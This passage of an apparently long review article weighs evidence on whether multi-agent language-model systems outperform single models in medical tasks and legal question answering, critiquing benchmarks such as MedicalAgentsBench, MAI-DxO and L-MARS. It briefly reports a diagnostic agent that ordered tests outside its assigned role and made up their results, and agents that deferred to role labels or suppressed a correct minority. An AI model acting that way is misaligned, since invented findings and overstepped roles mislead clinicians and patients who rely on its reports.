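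Zhu and colleagues measured the summaries with ROUGE-L, which rewards word sequences shared with a human-written reference, and SARI, which scores the words a writer adds, keeps and deletes. On plain-language summaries of Cochrane medical reviews, a conventional model trained on such summaries scored 42.2% on ROUGE-L, a single DeepSeek-V3 call with detailed instructions and two examples scored 35.6%, and the seven agents scored 34.3%. The single call also scored higher than the agents on ROUGE-L in three of the other four collections.

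Both measures favour a model that has learned the style of the references. They don't assess whether a patient would understand the summary, so the trained model's lead may mostly reflect style. The comparison between the single call and the agents is more informative, because neither had been trained on the collections. It provides no evidence that seven editorial roles work better than one good prompt, although the single call had the advantage of two examples.

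### Predicting deaths from patient records

The third kind of task was to predict from hospital records whether a patient would die in hospital. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

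On MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, the trained model AdaCare reached 94.3%. ColaCare, the best team, reached 82.9%, while its base model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 76.9% alone. A single call to GPT-4o reached 86.0%, which was higher than any team.

ColaCare's 6-point gain over its base model is weak evidence that discussion helps. The test had 200 patients but only 17 deaths, and the published spread implies a margin of error of about 9 points on each of the two scores. The area under the precision-recall curve, a second measure that is more sensitive to false alarms, rose only from 33.5% to 34.7%, while AdaCare scored 81.9%.

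AdaCare had learned from 8,750 other patients, whereas the language models had no training on the task. AdaCare also shares authors with the benchmark, and they may have known better than most how to train it. But the much more common LSTM and GRU networks, which also read a patient's record as a sequence, scored 93.1% and 92.5%, so the lead over the language models doesn't depend on AdaCare. XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data, was also trained on the task, but it received only the last visit from each record and scored 64.6%, below DeepSeek-V3.

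Trained models also did better on the other two prediction tasks. For 30-day readmission, the best trained model had an AUROC of 82.5%, against 68.9% for the best team. For deaths among COVID-19 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, AdaCare reached 99.0% after training on 140 patients, against 93.6% for the best team. That team, ReConcile, mixes base models, so its lead over DeepSeek-V3 alone may be partly due to the other models. The exam systems were not designed to rank patients by risk from columns of numbers, which is a different task from discussing a written case.

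### Analysing clinical data

Agents did best in the fourth kind of task, working with hospital data, which included extracting records, building a predictive model, drawing a chart or writing a report. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to draft requests for such work and selected 100 of them by hand. They compared a single DeepSeek-V3 call with three general-purpose agent systems (SmolAgents, OpenManus and Owl) running on the same model.

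Three computer science doctoral students judged the results. Their percentages add up to 27 satisfactory results across all 100 tasks for the single call, 40 each for SmolAgents and OpenManus, and 20 for Owl. Much of the difference was in how often the systems produced no usable output, which happened on 34 tasks for the single call, 11 for SmolAgents, 16 for OpenManus and 52 for Owl.

The advantage was largest on tasks with several steps. In predictive modelling with the Wuhan data, OpenManus succeeded on 5 of 12 tasks and the single call on 1. On tasks that only required extracting or summarising MIMIC-IV data, the single call and SmolAgents each succeeded on 10 of 12. Each group has only 12 or 13 tasks, so one task changes a success rate by about 8 percentage points. Even the combined lead of 40 to 27 is of borderline statistical significance if the results are treated as unpaired.

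The comparison also changes two things at once, the number of agents and their access to tools. The agent systems could run Python code, read the error messages and try again, while the single model wrote a program from a description of the data and had no chance to correct it. A fairer baseline would let one model run and repair its code. Without that baseline, the result is stronger evidence for access to tools than for teamwork.

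### A more favourable result on hard questions

Ordinary exam questions may leave a good base model too little room to improve. Tang, Shao and colleagues (*MEDAGENTSBENCH*, 2025) therefore selected the 862 hard questions mentioned earlier from eight existing collections, including MedQA and PubMedQA. The set is now called MedicalAgentsBench.

On these questions, o3-mini scored 27.8% alone, 32.7% with chain-of-thought prompting and 35.1% inside MDAgents. Chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no agents, therefore accounts for 4.9 of the 7.3 points gained. The remaining 2.4 points are within the margin of error of about 3 points expected for a paired comparison on 862 questions, though using three runs narrows that margin somewhat.

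The result also depends on the base model. The next table gives averages over nine groups of questions. For o3-mini, these averages differ from the overall scores above by up to 0.3 points.

| Base model | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | MedAgents | MDAgents | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% | Self-Refine, 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% | AFlow, 29.8% |
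| o1-mini | 28.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% | MultiPersona, 29.4% |
| o3-mini | 33.0% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 35.2% | MDAgents, 35.2% |

MDAgents had the lowest average of all the methods tested with the first three models and the highest with the fourth, o3-mini. Perhaps o3-mini is better at triage or makes better use of a team's reports. The pattern could also be due to chance, given how many combinations the researchers tried. Either way, the o3-mini result alone would give the wrong idea of how MDAgents usually performs.

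The other winners use simpler or more automated designs. In Self-Refine, one model criticises and revises its own answer. MultiPersona has one model play several characters. AFlow automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls, and some of its designers helped create this benchmark.

### What happens when models choose the questions

Shao and colleagues kept questions that fewer than half of ten models answered correctly. The ten included GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini, the four models they later used to compare methods. They acknowledge that this makes the test partly circular.

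As an extreme case, suppose a researcher asks a model many three-option medical questions with a plain prompt and keeps only those it gets wrong. The plain prompt scores zero on that set by construction. A program that picks answers at random scores about 33%, so it appears to improve on the plain prompt by 33 points without using any medical knowledge.

The filter in MedicalAgentsBench is milder, but it still pushes scores on the benchmark's PubMedQA questions well below chance. These questions have three options, yet GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of them correctly and the best of the ten models 16.2%. With o3-mini, MDAgents scored 20.4% on these questions and chain-of-thought 15.0%. That difference accounts for more than a quarter of MDAgents' average lead, although random guessing would have beaten both methods.

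Gains over zero-shot prompting are the most suspect, because the ten models' zero-shot answers determined which questions the filter kept. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU academic exam, o3-mini scored 69.7% before filtering and 15.0% after it. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the filtered score to 40.3%. The 15.0% is an average over three runs that barely differed, so the failures weren't just bad luck in a single run. The filter had collected questions on which zero-shot prompting tended to fail, so almost any other prompt would have had an advantage.

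The filter can also distort comparisons between base models. Six of the ten models were ordinary language models and four were reasoning models. A question that all four reasoning models got right and all six others got wrong had a success rate of 40%, so it counted as hard. If only the six ordinary models got it right, the rate was 60% and the question was ineligible. The rule therefore favours reasoning models, although they also scored well on several of the unfiltered tests.

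Models may also fail a question because it is faulty, so a filter for difficulty will tend to collect faulty questions along with truly difficult ones. Medical students reviewed the set and removed faulty items, such as one whose answer key gave the wrong nerve for chewing. But one example that Shao and colleagues give of multi-step reasoning asks about a drug's effect "as depicted with the dashed line" on a graph that a text-only model can't see.

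### How the conclusion changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested agent systems only with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They concluded that a base model's reasoning ability might matter more than the framework around it, and recommended reasoning models and automated workflow search. For the current version, they also ran most of the methods on o1-mini and o3-mini. They now present agents and internal reasoning as two ways to improve accuracy. Adding agents to a fixed model raises the cost, while switching to a reasoning model can lower it. The best combination in the new results uses agents with a reasoning model.

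Some of the old scores changed as well. With GPT-4o, MedAgents rose from 8.0% to 37.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions and MDAgents from 8.0% to 39.7%, while chain-of-thought rose only from 35.0% to 37.7%. The base model had the same name throughout, so the most likely cause is a change in the code or prompts. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and a program written for four could easily misread the answers. Across all nine groups, MedAgents had trailed chain-of-thought by 4.3 points and now trailed by 0.3.

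The same research group tested the same systems twice and got results almost 30 points apart on one group of questions, which matters for interpreting MDAgents' reversal on MedQA. An independent comparison is not necessarily more accurate than the designers' own, because outsiders may run a complicated system badly, and a workflow with many calls can go wrong in more places than a single prompt.

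### What the agents do when they confer

Accuracy scores don't measure whether the simulated doctors check one another's work. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined the discussions themselves. They audited 14,400 cases, testing six multi-agent systems, including MedAgents, MDAgents, ColaCare and ReConcile, on 100 questions from each of 24 combinations of dataset and base model. The base models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were newer than those in the other two studies.

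GPT-5.2 labelled problems in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts then grouped the labels into ten types of failure. Experts who annotated another 360 logs found no further types and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the full audit, Gemini 3 Flash read each discussion at set points and recorded which failures had occurred, without changing the discussion.

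Three medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions, 200 that flagged a failure and 200 that did not. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the flagged failures and found 6 that the auditor had missed. The rates below are therefore rough, since about a quarter of the flags were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models under audit, which is a further reason for caution.

The most common failure was that agents restated an initial view instead of going back to the evidence, which at least one agent did in 98.4% of cases. One instance in a long discussion was enough to count, but the rate was still 86.9% when the researchers counted individual checks. Repeating a correct answer doesn't reduce accuracy, but a unanimous panel shouldn't reassure a doctor much, because the later opinions are mostly copies of the earlier ones.

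In 28.8% of cases, the auditor found deference to authority, meaning that the system treated an agent's role as sufficient reason to accept its answer. If the auditor's average error rates apply to this failure, the true figure is nearer 24%. In one example about a pelvic scan, two specialists supported the first option, but the agent writing the synthesis followed the agent labelled as a radiologist and chose the second, even though all the specialists were the same base model.

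In 5.1% of audited cases, an incorrect majority of agents overrode a correct minority. In one case, an agent noticed enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the final answer followed two agents who called them normal. The audited cases include those in which all agents agreed from the start, so the 5.1% understates how often a correct minority loses when agents disagree.

Both problems were more frequent in later rounds. Deference to authority rose from 35.3% of checks at the first synthesis to 68.8% at the third, and suppression of a correct minority rose from about 4% to between 17% and 19%. Zhu, Gu and colleagues interpret the first trend as authority bias growing stronger. But systems such as MedAgents and ColaCare end a discussion once the agents agree, so the later rounds contain mostly contested cases. The rates may be higher because of which cases remain, not because the discussion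 of any given case got worse.

Specialist roles often added little. In 42.7% of cases, at least one agent failed to use knowledge appropriate to its assigned specialty. Systems that choose their own specialists sometimes chose unsuitable ones. MedAgents, for example, assigned a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to a microscope slide of cervical tissue, but no pathologist. In these systems, the auditor found a mismatch between role and task in 78.7% of cases on the pathology image test, compared with 2.5% on one of the radiology tests.

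Some combinations of system, model and dataset were more accurate than a single zero-shot call, but many were less accurate when the single model was already strong. Each combination was tested on 100 questions, so many of the individual differences are too small to interpret. The audit doesn't establish how many wrong answers the failures caused.

Shao and colleagues describe two cases that suggest when discussion might help. In one, a patient had a bone infection after a cat bite. Three simulated experts reasoned from the severity of the infection, missed the significance of the bite and agreed on the wrong antibiotic, while a single model that criticised its own answer found the right one. In the other, a patient in septic shock needed a further drug to raise blood pressure. The simulated experts disagreed at first, compared their reasons against the treatment guidelines and corrected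 a mistake that the single model had made. Panel members can correct each other only when they make different mistakes, and copies of one base model will often make the same ones.

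## What does a simulated panel of doctors add when the case unfolds step by step?

Someone answering an exam question is given the facts and only has to reach a conclusion. A doctor with a new patient also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop, and a wrong early guess can misdirect the whole investigation. A panel of agents might therefore help more with cases that unfold step by step than with exam questions, because there are more decisions to check.

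The best-known study is from Microsoft. With a strong base model, its simulated panel greatly reduced the estimated cost of medical tests, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be luck. Accuracy rose much more with weaker models. Researchers who used other simulators have had less success.

### A benchmark that reveals facts only on request

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, built from 304 difficult teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved. The person or model being tested can then ask questions, order specific tests or give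 a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and returns only the information requested. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work". If the published case doesn't include a requested result, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the rest of the file. In early trials it returned "Not Available" instead, but that showed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

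Invented results may still make cases easier, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. In a transcript published by Nori and colleagues, the panel worked on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. After a normal antibody test, the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition, first and named the biopsy and X-ray findings that would support it. Both tests then returned those findings. The gatekeeper had invented all three results. Hospital test results are often less clear-cut, so scores on this benchmark may be somewhat too high for everyone tested.

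Another model, o3, grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient would get largely the same treatment as with the true diagnosis. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with o3's verdict on five.

The benchmark also estimates what each investigation would cost. A round of questions counts as one $300 visit, however many questions it includes, and ends when the doctor or model orders a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.

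### Five roles for one model

Microsoft's panel is called MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. One base model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could rule it out.
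- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In one version, a separate model call estimates the price of the proposed tests, and the panel can then cancel some of them.

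Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 kept pursuing antibiotic poisoning as the cause. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin taken in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A toxic alcohol test then found raised acetone, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

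This example came from a review of cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, so it can't show how often the roles make such a difference. Nori and colleagues report that, in the cases they inspected, the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis, while o3 alone seemed to keep its initial diagnosis.

### What the panel added to o3

The results for o3 separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the panel. Every model was tested on all 304 cases, and the physicians on the 56 most recent.

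| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Ensemble of o3 panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel got about ten more cases right than o3 alone, a 3.3-point gain that was not statistically significant. It also cost 40% less, a statistically significant reduction. With a budget, the panel cost about 70% less than o3 alone and was about as accurate. The ensemble runs several panels on the same case and has another panel choose the final diagnosis. It got about 21 more cases right than o3 alone, the only significant accuracy gain for o3.

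These costs are for visits and tests. Running the model cost only about $0.15 per case, so the savings, if real, would be many times the cost of the panel's extra calls.

### Were the baselines strong enough?

When used alone, o3 was prompted to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. The panel had a role devoted to saving money and a limit of three tests per round. An obvious baseline would be o3 alone with the same limit and one extra sentence asking it to avoid unnecessary expense. Nori and colleagues don't report such a test, so the saving could come largely from the instruction to economise rather than from the debate among roles.

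Small changes in the rules can greatly affect the cost. On the 56 most recent cases, the o3 panel cost $5,084 per case when it could make several requests at once and $3,991 when it made them one at a time. Its accuracy was 83.9% either way.

The way questions are priced may also favour the panel. In the published transcript, the panel asked the 63-year-old woman whether she had had any scans and what they showed. The gatekeeper returned detailed CT and MRI findings within the $300 visit. An agent that ordered the same scans would have had to pay for them. Checking for existing results is good medical practice, but a single model could also do this if its prompt suggested it.

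The ensemble should be compared with several independent runs of plain o3 and a final step that chooses among their diagnoses, but the paper doesn't include this baseline. Repeated attempts often raise accuracy without any role play, and going from one panel to several added 3.6 points, slightly more than going from plain o3 to one panel. Nori and colleagues also don't test the panel with individual roles removed, so their results don't show whether Dr. Challenger, for instance, improves accuracy.

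### The comparison with physicians

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's June 2025 announcement of the system, King and Nori wrote that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, and was more cost-effective than the physicians. The paper supports both claims, but for different versions of the system. The ensemble that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did. The version that cost about 20% less than the physicians scored 79.9%.

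Most of the simulated panel's lead over physicians came from the base model. Plain o3 scored almost four times as high as the physicians, and plain GPT-4o was more accurate and cheaper than the best individual physician, who got 41% right.

The physicians also worked under unusual restrictions. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They were asked to complete as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The 21 participants practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists, so none specialised in the rare diseases that make up much of this series.

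Nori and colleagues didn't let the doctors search the web because the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-generated summaries. They chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields. They acknowledge that a generalist would normally consult colleagues or refer such patients to a specialist, and they ask whether a model with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital team. The result is reasonable evidence that o3 can draw on more knowledge of rare diseases than an unaided generalist can recall in 12 minutes, but it isn't an estimate of how often doctors misdiagnose such patients in practice.

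None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often the panel would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

### Weaker models gained more

Microsoft's team developed the panel mainly with GPT-4.1 and then ran it on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points over the plain prompt. The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, whose costs fell significantly instead.

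Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel gives weaker models a structure they can't supply themselves. With the plain prompt, these models tended to consider too few diagnoses, so they never ordered the tests that would have found the right one. A list of competing diagnoses may correct that, whether or not a simulated doctor keeps it. The stronger reasoning models already investigated widely and had less accuracy to gain.

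The 56 most recent cases provide a check on memorisation and tuning. The developers didn't run any version of the panel on them until the design was final, and most were published after the base models' training data ended. The panel did about as well on these cases as on the older ones and kept its advantage over plain prompting, so memorised cases are unlikely to explain the results. But with only 56 cases, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to confirm a gain as small as the one for o3.

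All of these base models date from 2025 or earlier, but there is some favourable evidence from newer ones. *VeriDx* (2026) describes a workflow that adds checks on the list of possible diagnoses and the choice of examinations. Its designers tested it on cases that unfold in stages, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With each model, the full workflow scored higher than the unchecked baseline on at least three of six quality measures.

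### MAI-DxO in another simulator

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Nori and colleagues said they were submitting it for peer review and looking into a public release of the benchmark. The nearest thing to a replication is *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used different cases. It ran MAI-DxO as a baseline for its own system, with three base models and two sets of 200 cases, one from MedQA exam questions and the other from MIMIC-IV hospital records. A language model played the patient, and another graded the diagnosis from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a success.

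| Cases | Base model | Success, plain prompt | Success, MAI-DxO | Cost, plain prompt | Cost, MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 75.0% | $1,063 | $2,460 |
| MedQA | Kimi K2 | 66.8% | 64.0% | $1,457 | $2,221 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.3 | 65.7% | 50.3% | $1,857 | $3,029 |
| MIMIC-IV | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8% | 45.0% | $737 | $1,497 |
| MIMIC-IV | Kimi K2 | 54.2% | 45.0% | $1,041 | $957 |
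| MIMIC-IV | Llama 3.3 | 50.3% | 30.8% | $1,164 | $1,820 |

MAI-DxO raised the success rate in one of six comparisons and lowered it in the other five. It also cost more in five of the six. With 200 cases, the 2.8-point drop for Kimi K2 on MedQA could easily be due to chance, but the drops of 15 and 20 points for Llama 3.3 are unlikely to be.

Tan and colleagues think the panel's instructions are too complicated for less capable models, but Microsoft found that weaker models gained the most. A limit of 20 turns per case may partly explain the panel's losses. The Llama 3.3 panel used about 17 turns on average, so it probably ran out of turns in many cases, while the plain model needed about four. The limit can't explain everything, because the DeepSeek-V3 panel averaged only 11 turns on the hospital records and still lost 12 points. Outsiders may also have run a complicated system less well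 than its designers did, which is a possible explanation for the reversal of MDAgents' results on MedQA too.

The plain prompt also differed, as it included the number of turns available and an instruction to be "efficient and accurate". With that prompt, the single model was usually the cheaper option. This fits the suspicion that o3's $7,850 bill was partly due to the lack of any instruction to economise, although the cases, models and price estimates also differed.

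Tan and colleagues' own system succeeded in 79% to 93% of cases and cost less than the plain prompt in all six comparisons. Instead of adding more simulated doctors, it gives the model a table of medical knowledge and a program that does arithmetic with it. A language model first builds the table, which records how typical each finding f is of each disease d. The weight w(d, f) is 4 for a hallmark of the disease, 1.5 for a common finding, −1.5 for an uncommon one and −4 for one that almost never occurs. As facts about the patient come in, the program scores each disease:

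S(d) = (sum of w(d, f) over findings present) − 0.6 × (sum of w(d, f) over findings absent)

It then ranks possible tests by how well they would distinguish between the most likely diseases, with a penalty for expense and invasiveness. The model receives these rankings but makes the final decision itself. In one case, a month-old premature baby had pauses in breathing and pale skin. The plain model ordered a $2,500 sleep study and missed the cause, while the system with the table ordered a $50 blood count that revealed anaemia.

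With Llama 3.3 on the MedQA cases, the success rate was 65.7% with the plain prompt, 77.5% with the table alone and 88.3% with the table and the scoring program. The system's designers reported these figures, and the table may have had an unfair advantage because it normally included the correct disease. On hospital cases whose diagnosis was missing from the table, the lead over plain DeepSeek-V3 was smaller but still useful, at 1.0 point on the ten-point scale compared with 1.7 points on the full set of hospital cases.

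### What matters in a simulated consultation?

Tan and colleagues based part of their simulator on AgentClinic, an earlier benchmark in which one model plays the doctor and others play the patient, report test results and judge the diagnosis. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions one at a time and found that the number of turns affected the score most. GPT-4 got 52% of the MedQA-based cases right when it had 20 turns to question the patient or request tests, 25% when it had 10, and slightly less than 52% when it had 30. The choice of patient model mattered less. GPT-4's score as the doctor fell to 48% with GPT-3.5 as the patient and to 46% with Mixtral. A fair comparison between a panel and a single model therefore has to give both enough turns, because a difference in the number of turns could affect the score more than the panel does.

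Extra tools had uneven effects. A notebook that carried over from one case to the next raised Llama 3's accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms, from a low baseline of about 20%. GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool, including retrieval from medical textbooks.

Schmidgall and colleagues also instructed the simulated doctor to show cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to a recent case. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29%, while GPT-4's fell from 52% to 50%. If weaker models are generally easier to mislead, a role like Dr. Challenger would have more mistakes to correct, which would fit Microsoft's results. The experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because the biases came from instructions, and GPT-4 sometimes refused to follow them.

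In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) also used *AgentClinic* to compare Llama 4 alone with Llama 4 inside OpenManus, the general-purpose agent system that did fairly well at analysing hospital data. On the MedQA-based consultations, Llama 4 scored 51.4% alone and 48.1% inside OpenManus. A prompt written for medical work raised the system's score to 56.5%, and encouraging it to use its tools raised the score to 60.3%. That 8.9-point lead over Llama 4 alone was not statistically significant, and achieving it took almost 12 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

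The same system did better on the 862 hard exam questions that Shao and colleagues had collected, where it scored 30.3% against 23.2% for Llama 4 alone, a significant difference. In this study, at least, agents were no more helpful in a consultation than on written questions.

Liu and colleagues also found that a single model can fail by never reaching a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 scored 3.3% on consultations that began with a medical image, mostly because it gave no diagnosis within 20 turns in 93.3% of them. Any workflow that forced the model to answer would look like a large improvement over that baseline.

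### Why did the best components make a poor team?

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested combining the best model for each step of diagnosis, using the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). One agent requested examinations and tests, a second classified laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

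Bedi and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the best model for each job. They chose GPT-4o to gather information, GPT-4.1 to interpret laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis. On 1,190 other cases, this "best of breed" team got 67.7% right, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other teams and 75.6% for the best single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They call this result the optimization paradox.

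Their error analysis traces much of the problem to the first step. GPT-4o stopped gathering information too early in 7.1% of cases, compared with 1.9% for the agent in the best team. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. This happened in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the best team.

Bedi and colleagues' detailed results suggest that the failure came from choosing the wrong model to gather information. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that models from different companies work poorly together. Their rule for choosing the model rewarded covering many of the recommended tests per test ordered, so it favoured a model that ordered few. The rule also required a model to cover more than half of the recommended tests. GPT-4o met this requirement when it handled whole cases alone, but it covered only 46% in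 the team. All seven teams in which GPT-4o gathered the information scored below 72%, including one made up entirely of GPT-4o agents. The three teams in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered it scored between 75.9% and 77.4%.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of medical agents should assess reasoning, safety and use of resources as well as the final answer. Bedi and colleagues' results support looking at the process, since an accuracy score would not have revealed the invented test results. But a process measure can also mislead. Across Bedi and colleagues' 34 systems, the measure used to select GPT-4o had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

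The 77.4% score doesn't show that teams beat single models, either. Bedi and colleagues picked the best of 26 teams and the best of eight single models by their scores on the test cases, so the teams had more chances to score well by luck. A better comparison uses the same base model for all three jobs. The differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Base model | One agent | Three agents | Difference |
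|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 77.0% | +13.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.1% | 75.0% | +3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 74.3% | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 75.9% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0% | 72.4% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 71.0% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.0% | 54.0% | −20.0 |

Dividing the work helped four models and hurt four others. o3-mini gained a lot because, on its own, it ordered almost no tests and guessed from the patient's history. In the team, one agent only gathered information, so the diagnosis was based on findings. A single prompt requiring o3-mini to examine the patient before answering might have achieved much the same gain.

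### Adding weaker models

MAI-DxO's ensemble combined several runs of one strong model. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Occam's Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis*, instead combined models of different quality. They wanted a system that a clinic with a poor internet connection could run on its own server, and tested five open models on 915 complex cases from 28 specialties. The best single model, GPT-oss-20b, put the correct diagnosis first in 51.6% of cases. An adaptive system that also used mid-tier models and weighted the models differently did so in 46.9%, and its safety score was also significantly lower.

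Cai and colleagues call this "ensemble degradation". A second model can help when it has knowledge the first lacks, as in Bao and colleagues' system, which chose models by their record in each specialty. But if the other models are usually less accurate and the system can't identify their correct answers, their votes will replace good answers with bad ones. The single model was also faster, at about 30 seconds per case compared with 200 for a simpler voting system built from the same pool.

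## What do agents add to legal research and legal question answering?

Agents help most with legal questions whose answers depend on law newer than the base model's training data. Most of this benefit comes from access to current sources, which plain RAG also provides. In the most direct comparison, the multi-agent system L-MARS answered 46 of 50 questions correctly and plain RAG answered 45. L-MARS did better on citations, although a human check gave reason to doubt the scoring. Papers on other agentic legal tools report larger gains, but the designers usually also changed the model's training or its sources when they added agents.

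### Why law invites agents

A base model's knowledge stops when its training ends, but the law keeps changing. In 2025, for example, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised that year's US standard tax deduction for a single filer to $15,750, and a model trained before the change would give an older figure. Rules also differ between jurisdictions, so a correct statement of Californian employment law may be wrong in Texas. And a lawyer needs a real source for each claim, because a court won't accept a statute the model invented.

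Liu and colleagues argue that agents address these problems by basing answers on statutes, case databases and other records that a reader can check, rather than on the model itself. They add that several agents can review one another's work, as colleagues in a law firm do.

Legal rules change and differ between jurisdictions, and answers need sources. These are reasons to give a model a search tool. But a single model can search, read and cite, so the case for using several agents depends on whether one agent's review catches another's mistakes.

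### One question through L-MARS

Yuan and Wang give the example of a question about the 2025 standard deduction with four possible answers: $14,600, $15,000, $15,350 and $15,750. On its own, GPT-4o-mini chose $15,350. When prompted to reason step by step, it recalled the 2024 figure of $14,600, added an estimate for inflation and again chose $15,350.

The full version of L-MARS would answer this question by searching the web and judging the results in a loop. The search agent opens the top three results and keeps about 2,500 characters from each, around the sentence that best matches the search engine's snippet. If these passages came from a forum such as Reddit, the judge agent would probably reject them and write a new query aimed at official sources. Once the judge agent accepts the evidence or the system reaches a fixed search limit, the summary agent chooses an option and cites its sources.

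L-MARS found current pages from the US tax authority and chose $15,750, the correct answer.

Yuan and Wang write that the query agent breaks a question into structured searches, but in their published code it only trims stray spaces from the question and passes it on, labelled as a high-priority web search. The judge is therefore the only agent that can improve a query, and Yuan and Wang left it out of some of their main tests.

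### Access to sources or extra agents?

The next table gives the L-MARS results by measure, all reported in 2026. Serper and Tavily are web search services.

| Test | Base model | Model alone | Plain RAG | L-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent law, 50 questions, earlier run | GPT-4o-mini | 58% | Not reported | 96% |
| Recent law, 50 questions, later run | A stronger model | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Bar exam, 594 questions, Serper | GPT-4o-mini | 55.2% | Not reported | 55.9% |
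| Bar exam, 594 questions, Tavily | GPT-4o-mini | 55.2% | Not reported | 54.4% |
| Citation audit, 100 questions, score from 0 to 1 | Not stated here | Not applicable | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The 38-point gain in the first row is far too large to be due to chance. L-MARS correctly answered 19 questions that GPT-4o-mini alone got wrong, and missed none that GPT-4o-mini alone got right. But this run used a simple mode with no judge. The system searched the web once with the user's question and had the model answer from the results, which is very close to plain RAG. Yuan and Wang themselves attribute the gain mainly to web retrieval.

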